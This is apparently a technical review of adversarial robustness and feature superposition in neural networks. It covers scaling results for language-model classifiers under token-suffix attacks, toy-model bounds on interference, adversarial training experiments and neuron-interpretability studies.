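In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues examined whether larger language models are harder to attack. They trained models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each text and repeatedly replaced them to make the model misclassify the text.

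Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

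Adversarial training was more reliable and brought the attack's success rate below 5% for models of all sizes. The larger models needed fewer rounds of training but more computation in total. They kept any initial advantage in robustness but did not increase it. Larger models were also more robust when the attack inserted its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. No model was reliably robust to tokens placed at the beginning.

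For a model of fixed size, doubling the computation used for both attack and defence favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

The universal law does not apply directly to these experiments. It concerns small changes to continuous inputs, but text consists of discrete tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an attacker can choose among roughly 10^47 different ten-token endings, and these do not form a small ball around the original text. The Lipschitz constant would also depend on how one measures the distance between texts.

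The law's isoperimetry assumption is another problem for text. If we represent each token by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the tokens are the coordinate vectors from the earlier example, where the factor d disappeared. Long strings of independent tokens have a property similar to isoperimetry if distance is the number of changed tokens, but the words in real text depend on one another.

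It is also unclear which examples n should count. Howe and colleagues trained on 20,000 texts per task, so even their smallest model had 380 parameters per text. But the Pythia models they used had already learned from about 300 billion tokens.

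## How much extra width does superposition predict that robustness needs?

The universal law concerns parameters, while superposition predicts how many dimensions a representation needs. To keep interference constant under attack, a layer's dimensions must grow in proportion to the number of features it represents. A short calculation about linear readouts gives this result, and small trained networks roughly match it. In image classifiers, giving each class its own dimension in the last layer has hardly improved robustness.

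### An attack on the toy autoencoder

With M feature values x and m dimensions, the small network in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column j of the matrix W is the direction of feature j. The weights are tied, so the network uses the same direction to write a feature into h and to read it out. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are the inputs, so an attacker can change each one directly.

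Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions and that the dot product of two feature directions typically has size 0.2. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of the first feature is its own value plus or minus about 0.2 times each of the other 99. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 can move the readout by 0.1 by changing only the first feature. Spreading the same budget across all 100 features in proportion to their weights in the readout changes the first feature by only 0.045 and a typical other feature by 0.009, but moves the readout by 0.22.

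Elhage and colleagues tested such attacks with perturbations up to one tenth of the average input length. They first searched for perturbations by gradient descent, but on very sparse inputs the output ReLUs are off 99% of the time, so the gradient is usually zero. They therefore calculated the best attack on each readout from the weights and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability increased more than threefold compared with a network without superposition. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, a measure that Gorton and Lewis (2025) also used to study adversarial training.

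More training data would not necessarily remove this weakness, because superposition can be the best solution for unaltered inputs. But the experiment varied the sparsity of the features, not the width of the layer. Sparsity also changes the inputs, so superposition may not account for the whole increase. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

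### The smallest possible amplification

The following calculation was done for this report. Its main step is a standard bound that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Let every feature direction have length 1, and let G be the M × M matrix of their pairwise dot products, so its diagonal entries are 1. A perturbation δ changes readout j by the dot product of row j of G and δ. If δ has ℓ2 length ε, the largest possible change is ε times the ℓ2 length of row j. We therefore need to find how short the rows can be.

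The diagonal entries of G add up to M, and so do its eigenvalues. Since the directions lie in m dimensions, G has rank at most m, so at most m eigenvalues are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to M/m, which gives M²/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squared lengths of the M rows, so the average squared row length is at least M/m. At least one readout therefore amplifies the perturbation by

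√(M/m) or more.

For 100 features, this is √5, or about 2.2, in 20 dimensions and 1 in 100 dimensions. The five features of the pentagon all have an amplification of exactly √2.5, or about 1.6, so no other arrangement of five features in two dimensions has a lower maximum.

A readout should respond to its own feature, so an amplification of 1 is harmless. Excluding that response, interference amplifies a perturbation by at least √(M/m − 1) in some readout, where M is the number of features and m is the number of dimensions. This lower bound is 2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions and 0 when every feature has its own dimension.

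To keep the amplification at or below A, the layer needs at least M/A² dimensions, where M is the number of features. For A = 2, that is one dimension for every four features. The bound resembles the √(n/k) in the two-layer conjecture, but n is the number of training points rather than features.

Without an attacker, the width can grow much more slowly. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that if at most k features are active at once, one linear map can read them all to a fixed accuracy from a layer of width on the order of k²·log M. For a fixed k, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of M, the number of features. An attacker removes this advantage by making all the features slightly active at once.

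In the autoencoder, W has Mm entries and b has M. With M = 100 features, widening the layer from m = 20 to m = 100 dimensions raises the number of parameters from 2,100 to 10,100.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε (the ℓ∞ measure) can move some readout by at least ε·M/m. This is because no entry of G exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the absolute values in each row add up to at least the sum of their squares. The required width is again proportional to M.

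The bound holds for any linear readouts, tied or not, that return their own features at full strength. A readout can reduce its average error by returning less than the full value, and Shi and colleagues calculate how much this helps when all features vary independently by the same amount. For evenly spread directions, the best readouts have an average squared error M/m times smaller than the tied ones. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the error is five times smaller, but the readouts return only a fifth of each feature's value. The interference shrinks by the same factor as the signal, so the attacker's advantage relative to the signal is still 2.2.

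The readout directions in the last layer of real classifiers provide a rough example. If each output counts as one feature and all directions have the same length, the minimum amplification is 1.4 for ResNet-18, with 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions, and 5.6 for Llama 3 8B, with roughly 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. These figures describe perturbations of the features, but an attacker who changes pixels or text can only affect those features through the earlier layers, which may amplify some changes and block others.

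### The scale of the weights

One objection to the autoencoder experiment is that its measure of superposition depends on the scale of the weights. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of features per dimension as the sum of the squared entries of W, divided by m. Each feature contributes about 1 to the sum if the network represents it and about 0 if it doesn't. But in a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying a weight matrix by 2 makes this measure four times larger without changing the predicted classes or how the network packs its features.

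Training fixes the scale of this autoencoder's weights, so the objection doesn't apply here, although it holds for classifiers in general. The autoencoder's output has to match its input in size, and it uses W twice, so doubling W would multiply the reconstruction by about four and greatly increase the loss.

Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for single features that doesn't depend on scale. The dimensionality of feature i is

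Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / (sum over all features j of (ûᵢ·wⱼ)²),

where wᵢ is column i of W and ûᵢ is the same direction with length 1. Doubling W multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four. A feature with its own dimension has Dᵢ = 1, and each feature in the pentagon has Dᵢ = 2/5. For directions of length 1, the denominator is the squared length of row i of G, so the amplification of readout i is exactly 1/√Dᵢ. This measure is therefore a better choice for comparing networks whose weights have different scales.

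The squares in these formulas may also explain why vulnerability tracked features per dimension (M/m) instead of its square root. The autoencoder's loss is a squared error, and the square of the minimum amplification is M/m.

### What thresholds and sparsity change

The calculation leaves out the ReLU, which makes superposition worthwhile. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, where two features share one dimension along opposite directions. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is either 0 or 1, the reconstruction fails only when both are active. If each is active 5% of the time, that happens in one input in 400. The ReLU readouts then explain about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains only half, however sparse the features are.

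The ReLU protects much less against an attacker. Suppose the first feature is active and the second is not. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower the first by 0.07 and raise the second by 0.07, which lowers the first readout by 0.14. The ReLU is on, so it passes the whole change through, and the amplification is √2, as in the linear calculation.

For an inactive feature, a negative bias acts as a threshold. With 100 features in 20 dimensions and a bias of −0.2, a typical readout of zero stays at zero until the perturbation's length exceeds about 0.09. With 100 dimensions, the same bias would block perturbations of up to 0.2. The drawback is that the bias also subtracts 0.2 from every active feature.

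Attacks are weaker if features cannot be negative, because an attacker can then raise absent features but not lower them. In the pentagon, the amplification for raising an inactive readout falls from 1.58 to 1.09. For lowering a readout whose own feature is the only active one, it falls only to 1.52, since the attacker can still reduce that feature and raise the two that point away from it. The linear calculation is therefore most accurate for active features, and it can greatly overstate the danger that an absent feature will seem present.

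Stevinson and colleagues checked whether adding a ReLU to a small classifier changes the direction of successful attacks. They derived the best perturbation for the linear version, then added a bias and a ReLU to the outputs and used projected gradient descent to find perturbations for the new version. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, almost the same as without the ReLU.

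### More classes in the same width

The same small classifier provides a more direct test of width. Each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. One linear layer compresses the input into m dimensions, and another computes a score for each class. Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the correct label of any input, including an attacked one, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

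The best perturbation for turning class a into class b changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's readout direction overlaps with the difference between the readout directions of a and b. Under superposition, it therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size.

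Stevinson and colleagues then kept the width at two or five dimensions and added classes. An independent replication followed in 2026. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for an ℓ2 budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
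| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls with each added class per dimension in both versions. Even with one class per dimension, it is sometimes below 100%, although none of the 1,000 attacks in the separate test succeeded. Errors on unaltered inputs also reduce robust accuracy, but they may not explain the whole 8% shortfall in the original five-dimensional network.

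A rough calculation shows why the fall is so steep in two dimensions. If the class directions are evenly spaced and an input has one unit of evidence for a single class, the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer has length 0.50 with four classes, 0.29 with six and 0.19 with eight. Changing the correct label always takes a perturbation of length 0.71. With eight classes, the budget of 0.2 is therefore enough to fool the network even on an input with a full unit of evidence, and many inputs have less.

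Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could reduce robust accuracy even without superposition. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes largely removes this problem, and the networks with more dimensions were still much more robust. Five classes in five dimensions gave a robust accuracy of 92.0% in the original and 97.3% in the replication, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0% and 50.4%.

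The replication trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which probably explains why its two-dimensional networks were more robust. It also used a stronger attack, with larger steps and five random starting points, which the original paper describes but the released code left out. The stronger attack may be why its five-dimensional networks scored lower at two or more classes per dimension.

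The two versions give different results on whether width helps when the number of classes per dimension stays the same. In the original, the five-dimensional networks were more robust at two, three and four classes per dimension. In the replication, they were less robust at two, about equal at three and more robust only at four. The √(M/m) bound depends only on that ratio, so the replication fits it somewhat better.

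In both the original and the replication, attacks closely followed the predicted direction. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97 in the original and 1.00 in the replication, where each attack could continue after its first success. But random perturbations that happened to succeed also had similarities between 0.21 and 0.64 with the best perturbation, so part of the agreement comes from selecting attacks that work.

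Interference also predicts when an attack on one network will fool another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When neighbouring classes tended to receive evidence together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend but different percentages.

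### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

Stevinson and colleagues also varied the width just before the class scores of a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. The table shows that the network was not much more robust with ten dimensions than with two, although it should have been if interference between the ten classes were the main cause of vulnerability. The figures are percentages, and the attack could change each colour value by up to 2/255.

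| Dimensions before the ten class scores | Unaltered images | Under attack | Ordinary corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Accuracy on images with noise, blur and other ordinary corruptions rose along with accuracy on unaltered images, while accuracy under attack barely changed. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that a general lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. But in the same results, removing most of the interference between classes in the last layer did not make the classifier robust.

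The last layer did affect the form of the attacks. When it had two dimensions, interference between the class directions strongly predicted how an attack changed the scores of unrelated classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet the attacks worked about as well. The attacks may have exploited superposition in earlier layers, where nobody knows the full list of features, or a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

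A layer may also use far fewer dimensions than it has. In transformers without a narrow layer, the final representation had 384 dimensions, but 29 captured 95% of its variation. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced this number to 6 and raised the correlation between interference and attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. Extra width can reduce interference only if training spreads features over the added dimensions.

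### Neurons or parameters?

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how large a network must be to compute M features at once. Their main example is M logical functions, each true when two particular inputs are both true. At most two inputs are active at a time.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. A general-purpose design must be able to produce the M outputs in any order, with its parameters alone determining the order. There are M! possible orders, so for almost all of them the parameters must hold at least about log₂(M!) bits, which is of order M·log M. The bound is still of this order if the network errs on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. When M is one million, an error-free network needs about 18.5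 million bits.

The number of neurons can be much smaller, because n neurons feeding n others have n² weights. If the network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, computing M functions requires n to be at least of order √(M·log M). With one layer and one bit per weight, a million functions would need at least 4,300 neurons.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks with about √M·log M neurons that compute all the functions without error. In the simplest case, each function is assigned a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed into that set. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so one active input gives 1 − 1 = 0 and two give 2 − 1 = 1. The sets overlap, but averaging over each set keeps the interference small, and a threshold at 1/2 removes it.

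Superposition therefore saves neurons but not parameters. The lower bound on parameters is the same with and without superposition. The construction for a million functions has about 20,000 neurons and 400 million weights per layer, ignoring constants. A network with one neuron per function needs a million neurons but only about three million non-zero parameters, because each neuron has two input weights and a bias.

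If a network had to give up superposition to become robust, its width might have to grow from roughly √M to M. The number of parameters would not need to grow if most weights could be zero. But in an ordinary dense layer, the number of weights would grow with the square of the width, so a layer with a million neurons would have a trillion weights.

These bounds apply to designs that must handle every order of the outputs, and a single fixed function can need less width. Shi and colleagues describe a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of d inputs with a width of about √d, up to logarithmic factors, although there are about d²/2 pairs. The results also assume true-or-false features and very sparse inputs. In Adler and Shavit's construction, the required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs active at once.

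Neither of these constructions has to withstand an attacker. Suppose a network stores a million features in 20,000 dimensions, its linear readouts return each feature at full strength, and a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 1/2. If each feature had its own dimension, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 could make an absent feature seem present. In superposition, at least one readout can amplify a perturbation by a factor of √50 (about 7.1) or more, so a perturbation of length about 0.07 can be enough.

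## Does training for robustness reduce superposition, and does network size matter?

If interference between crowded features makes a network fragile, adversarial training should lead it to represent fewer features per dimension. The effect should be strongest in small networks, which have the fewest dimensions for their features. Toy models do lose features under adversarial training, but in image classifiers the number of features can rise or fall, depending on the task, the layer and the network's width.

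### Adversarial training in a toy model

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the toy autoencoder from the previous section, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity, with features active in anywhere from all inputs to 10% of them. They then trained new networks over the same range for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked inputs. The attack added a little random noise to avoid zero gradients, then took one gradient step, and could move an input by a tenth of its ℓ2 length.

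At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large after adversarial training, while the features' overall arrangement stayed much the same. Because sparsity was held equal, a change in the inputs cannot explain the difference, whereas it could have in Elhage and colleagues' experiment.

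The measure of superposition is less reliable because it depends on the scale of the weights. If every feature direction shrinks from length 1 to 0.9, the measure drops by 19%, even though no feature has disappeared. Training against attacks could plausibly shrink the weights, since smaller weights reduce interference between features.

Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but to their surprise it dipped at the sparsity where the networks arrange their features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. The ReLU may explain the dip, because it lets only one readout of such a pair be on at a time. In a linear network, an attack on the shared dimension would change both readouts by the same amount, but the ReLU blocks one of the changes, which halves the squared error.

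Surprisingly, adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where the number of features per dimension sets only the minimum amplification, and an uneven arrangement can produce much more.

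### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) directly counted features in the same toy model. A feature counts as dropped if its direction is shorter than 0.01, so mild shrinkage of the weights doesn't affect the count. At all four sparsity levels in the study, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones. But Elimadi chose these levels, at which features are active in 10% to 22% of inputs, because the difference appears consistently there. When features are active in 30% or more of inputs, both kinds of network drop most of them, and at 2% or less, both keep them all.

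In another experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes "non-robust" features. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for patterns that help prediction but that small perturbations easily disrupt.

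The 30-fold gap in strength explains much of this clean result. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features account for almost all of that length. When each feature is active in 10% of inputs, the budget is about 0.94, nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore erase any weak feature or make an absent one seem present, but can change an active strong feature by only about a sixth.

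The weak features also have little effect on the autoencoder's loss. The loss is a squared error, so a feature 30 times weaker matters 900 times less, and ignoring all 70 weak features adds less than a tenth as much loss as ignoring one strong feature. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a feature being fragile from the effect of it being unimportant. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features in image classifiers as fragile but useful, and testing that case would require weak features that matter as much to the loss as strong ones.

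The experiment with equally strong features is better evidence that adversarial training reduces the number of features, at least within the narrow range of sparsity it tested. Even the networks that dropped 70 features kept some superposition, because the remaining 30 shared 20 dimensions.

### Robust ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet

Gorton and Lewis also compared existing ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The true features of these networks are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the four stages in each network. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sparse sum of learned feature directions. Each autoencoder had eight times as many learned features as the layer had dimensions.

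The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately with the number of active features fixed at 8, 16 or 32. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations first, so the result doesn't simply reflect smaller activations. They give the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 dimensions, which match the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has widths of 64 to 512, so it is unclear which network they measured.

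More superposition in a layer should raise the autoencoder's error, because there are more features to learn and more of them are active at once. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no change other than less superposition that would lower the error. But robust networks might also lower it by using fewer dimensions. If a layer's activations varied along only 30 directions, an autoencoder with 32 active features could reconstruct them perfectly, with or without superposition. The weight-decay experiment of Stevinson and colleagues suggests that using fewer dimensions doesn't imply less interference.

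Attacked images activated more of the learned features than unaltered images did. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a multi-step attack, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. Gorton and Lewis expected an increase because an attacker who exploits interference has to activate many features slightly. However, a sparse autoencoder may also activate extra features when it receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

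Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not directly change superposition in a real network to see how its robustness changed. They therefore can't say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples, and their results are compatible with several causes acting together. Adversarial training could also improve robustness in some other way and reduce superposition as a side effect.

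### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate a number of features instead of an error. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activation of all learned features, added up over the whole data set. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−(p₁·ln p₁ + p₂·ln p₂ + …))

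If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Rare and weak features therefore count for less than common and strong ones. Superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer, or channels in a convolutional layer. A ratio above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

On 100 toy models, the estimate from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the models' weights. The estimate's absolute value is less reliable because it depends on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty. With a weak penalty, the estimate kept rising as the autoencoder grew, because single features split into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings.

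### Narrow and wide networks

Bereska and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small clothing images, networks had to distinguish 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. The simplest fully connected networks had one hidden layer of 8, 32, 128 or 512 neurons, and the simplest convolutional ones had 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters. They also trained deeper versions of both, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the standard width.

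They trained each design without an attack and against multi-step attacks of increasing size ε, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST. They then fitted a straight line to the number of effective features as a function of ε. The slope shows whether adversarial training increased that number (positive) or reduced it (negative).

With two classes, adversarial training generally raised the count, to as much as twice its value after ordinary training. With ten classes, it tended to lower the count, by as much as 60% in some layers. With three classes, weak adversarial training often raised the count and strong adversarial training lowered it. The slopes were also lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

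Width had the opposite effect to difficulty. Networks with 8 neurons or 8 filters lost features on every task, while networks with 512 neurons or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. The slope rose by an average of 0.22 (standard error 0.04) for each unit increase in log width.

For ResNet-18, the slope rose by 31.0 per unit of log width (standard error 2.0, p = 0.004), though this fit uses only four widths. At a quarter of the standard width, adversarial training hardly changed the overall count. At double width, the slope approached 80 per unit of ε, which means an increase of about 2.5 times the original count at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

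Bereska and colleagues describe two regimes, which depend on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity (here its width). In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, it has no spare capacity, so it loses some features and may make the remaining ones more nearly perpendicular. Several patterns don't fit this account neatly. For example, some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and the fully connected and convolutional networks lost features in different layers.

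The shallow networks match the prediction that robust training reduces features most in small networks. However, a falling count could also mean that training failed. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues assigned every image to the same class, which requires hardly any features. The feature count alone therefore doesn't show whether training failed in this way or usefully reduced interference.

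ResNet-18 matches the prediction less well. The narrowest version should have lost the most features, but its overall count barely moved.

The gains in wide networks are weaker evidence against the interference explanation than Bereska and colleagues suggest. They take the gains to contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but they report each feature count relative to the same network after ordinary training, which doesn't show whether the count exceeds the number of neurons. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 50 to 100 effective features, it can still represent them all at right angles, so the new features need not interfere. The effective feature count, F, can also rise without new features if the network uses its existing ones more evenly.

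### Why the two ResNet-18 results differ

The two studies' results seem to conflict for the same type of network. One found signs of less superposition after adversarial training, and the other found more effective features at the standard width.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Widths tested | One | Four |
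| Learned features per dimension | 8 | 4 |
| Activations standardised | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Measure | Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active features | Effective number of features over the whole data set |
| Early stages after adversarial training | Lower error | Up to 50% fewer features |
| Late stages after adversarial training | Lower error | Up to four times as many features |

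The different data sets could explain the difference in results. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions just before its class scores, which is about 51 per class on CIFAR-10 and about half a dimension per class on ImageNet. ImageNet would then fall in the scarcity regime and CIFAR-10 in the abundance regime, so both results could be correct. This is a guess, because neither study trained ResNet-18 on both data sets.

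The studies' results agree for the early stages and differ only for the late ones. This agreement is not visible in the width statistics for ResNet-18 because Bereska and colleagues weight each layer by its number of parameters. The last two stages hold about 94% of a standard ResNet-18's parameters, so the loss of features in the early layers barely affects the average.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions for the same network. For example, a layer might have 40 perpendicular, equally common features, with each image activating exactly one. This layer has no superposition, and its effective number of features is 40, but an autoencoder that activates only one feature per image can reconstruct its activations perfectly. If adversarial training moved a network towards this arrangement, its reconstruction error would fall while its effective number of features rose.

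The scale of the activations is another possible cause. The autoencoders of Bereska and colleagues minimise the squared reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the sum of the feature activations. If a layer's activations double, the error can grow fourfold but the penalty only twofold, which halves the penalty's relative effect. A weaker penalty tends to produce more features. If adversarial training made the late layers' activations larger, the measured feature count could therefore rise even if the underlying features stayed the same. Applying both measures to the same networks, with standardised activations, would settle much of this.

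### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026, several studies questioned whether networks pack unrelated features together as much as interpretability researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while another 7% have two related jobs. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

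In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

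*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a layer in superposition, which represents more features than it has neurons, must have some neurons that respond to several features. The new findings are therefore evidence against heavy superposition among the neurons of a layer, at least where they activate strongly. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition, because a layer can have fewer features than neurons, all in perpendicular directions, and still spread each feature over many neurons.

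Weak activations may matter more to an attacker than to ordinary users. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks ("experts") of another Qwen model, and the model's loss on text rose by only 2.9%. But suppose a neuron responds to one main feature with weight 1 and to 400 others with weight 0.05 each. It would seem to respond only to the main feature, since changing any of the others alone barely affects it. If the ℓ2 norm of the total change is limited, an attacker who changes all the features at once can shift the neuron's activation √2 times as far as by changing only the main feature. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the factor is 21.

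If each neuron represents a single feature, that can imply superposition elsewhere in the network. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write into the same 4,096-dimensional vector that carries information between layers (the residual stream). If every neuron writes a different feature, one layer alone adds 3.5 features per dimension, and their directions can't all be perpendicular. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Gorton and Lewis measured the outputs of whole stages of ResNet-18, which resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons, so finding single-feature neurons wouldn't contradict their results.

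Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. This makes it less clear that the extra features an autoencoder learns from a layer of neurons reveal superposition, since some may be fragments of features that single neurons already represent.

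Network size also affects neurons differently than crowding would suggest. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that most neurons were understandable at every size. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. These networks had no adversarial training, but the results suggest that a small network may save space by making its features coarser instead of packing unrelated ones together.

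Larger language models use more neurons at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% versus 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons in total. Counting active neurons doesn't measure interference, and none of these neuron studies compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones.

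## Does superposition explain the capacity bounds?

Superposition explains some of the capacity bounds, but not the universal law of robustness. A single geometric argument gives both the penalty for superposition and the minimum number of dimensions that some robust networks need. The main bound on neurons has a similar formula but a different proof. The bounds on parameters resemble the superposition argument only in that both favour larger networks.

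### The case for superposition

When M features share m dimensions, at least one readout amplifies a perturbation by √(M/m) or more. A two-layer network with k neurons that fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k). The two formulas are identical if each memorized data point counts as a feature and each neuron as a dimension.

The simplest case supports this reading. Suppose a single linear neuron has to fit labels of ±1 at 100 perpendicular points of length 1. The smoothest solution multiplies each point by its label and adds the results, which gives a slope of √100 = 10. An attacker exploits this slope by moving the input slightly towards or away from all 100 points at once, which is also how attacks on superposed features work.

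In the wider networks that Bubeck and colleagues built, groups of training points with the same label share a neuron. If ten points share a neuron, its weight vector is roughly the sum of ten nearly perpendicular points, so the neuron is about √10 times as steep as one that fits a single point. It also responds to several unrelated inputs, as neurons often do in superposition. The whole network can be even steeper, because some inputs may activate several neurons at once.

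The comparison also fits the law's conditions, since the law applies only to networks that memorize label noise. If these networks store their training points as features, crowding among those features might explain why a smooth fit needs about one neuron per point.

### Networks that store data points as features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues tested whether networks do this. They trained the toy autoencoder on a fixed number of examples, T, whereas Elhage and colleagues had used an endless supply of new ones. Each example had 10,000 features, each active with a probability of 0.1%. They scaled every example to length 1, and most of their networks compressed it into two dimensions before reconstructing it.

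With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples formed a regular polygon in the hidden layer, with one corner per example. With about 5,000 examples or more, the network represented five of the true features as a pentagon and largely ignored the others. In between, neither pattern was clear, and the error on new examples rose before it fell again. This rise and fall, called double descent, often appears when labels are noisy, but here the targets contained no noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the double descent to the unavoidable error of compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions.

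Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes, although the networks switched to the true features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In Jermyn's two-dimensional networks, this switch happened once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. Jermyn also repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, and it replaced one of the five features. Memorized examples and true features can therefore compete for the same space.

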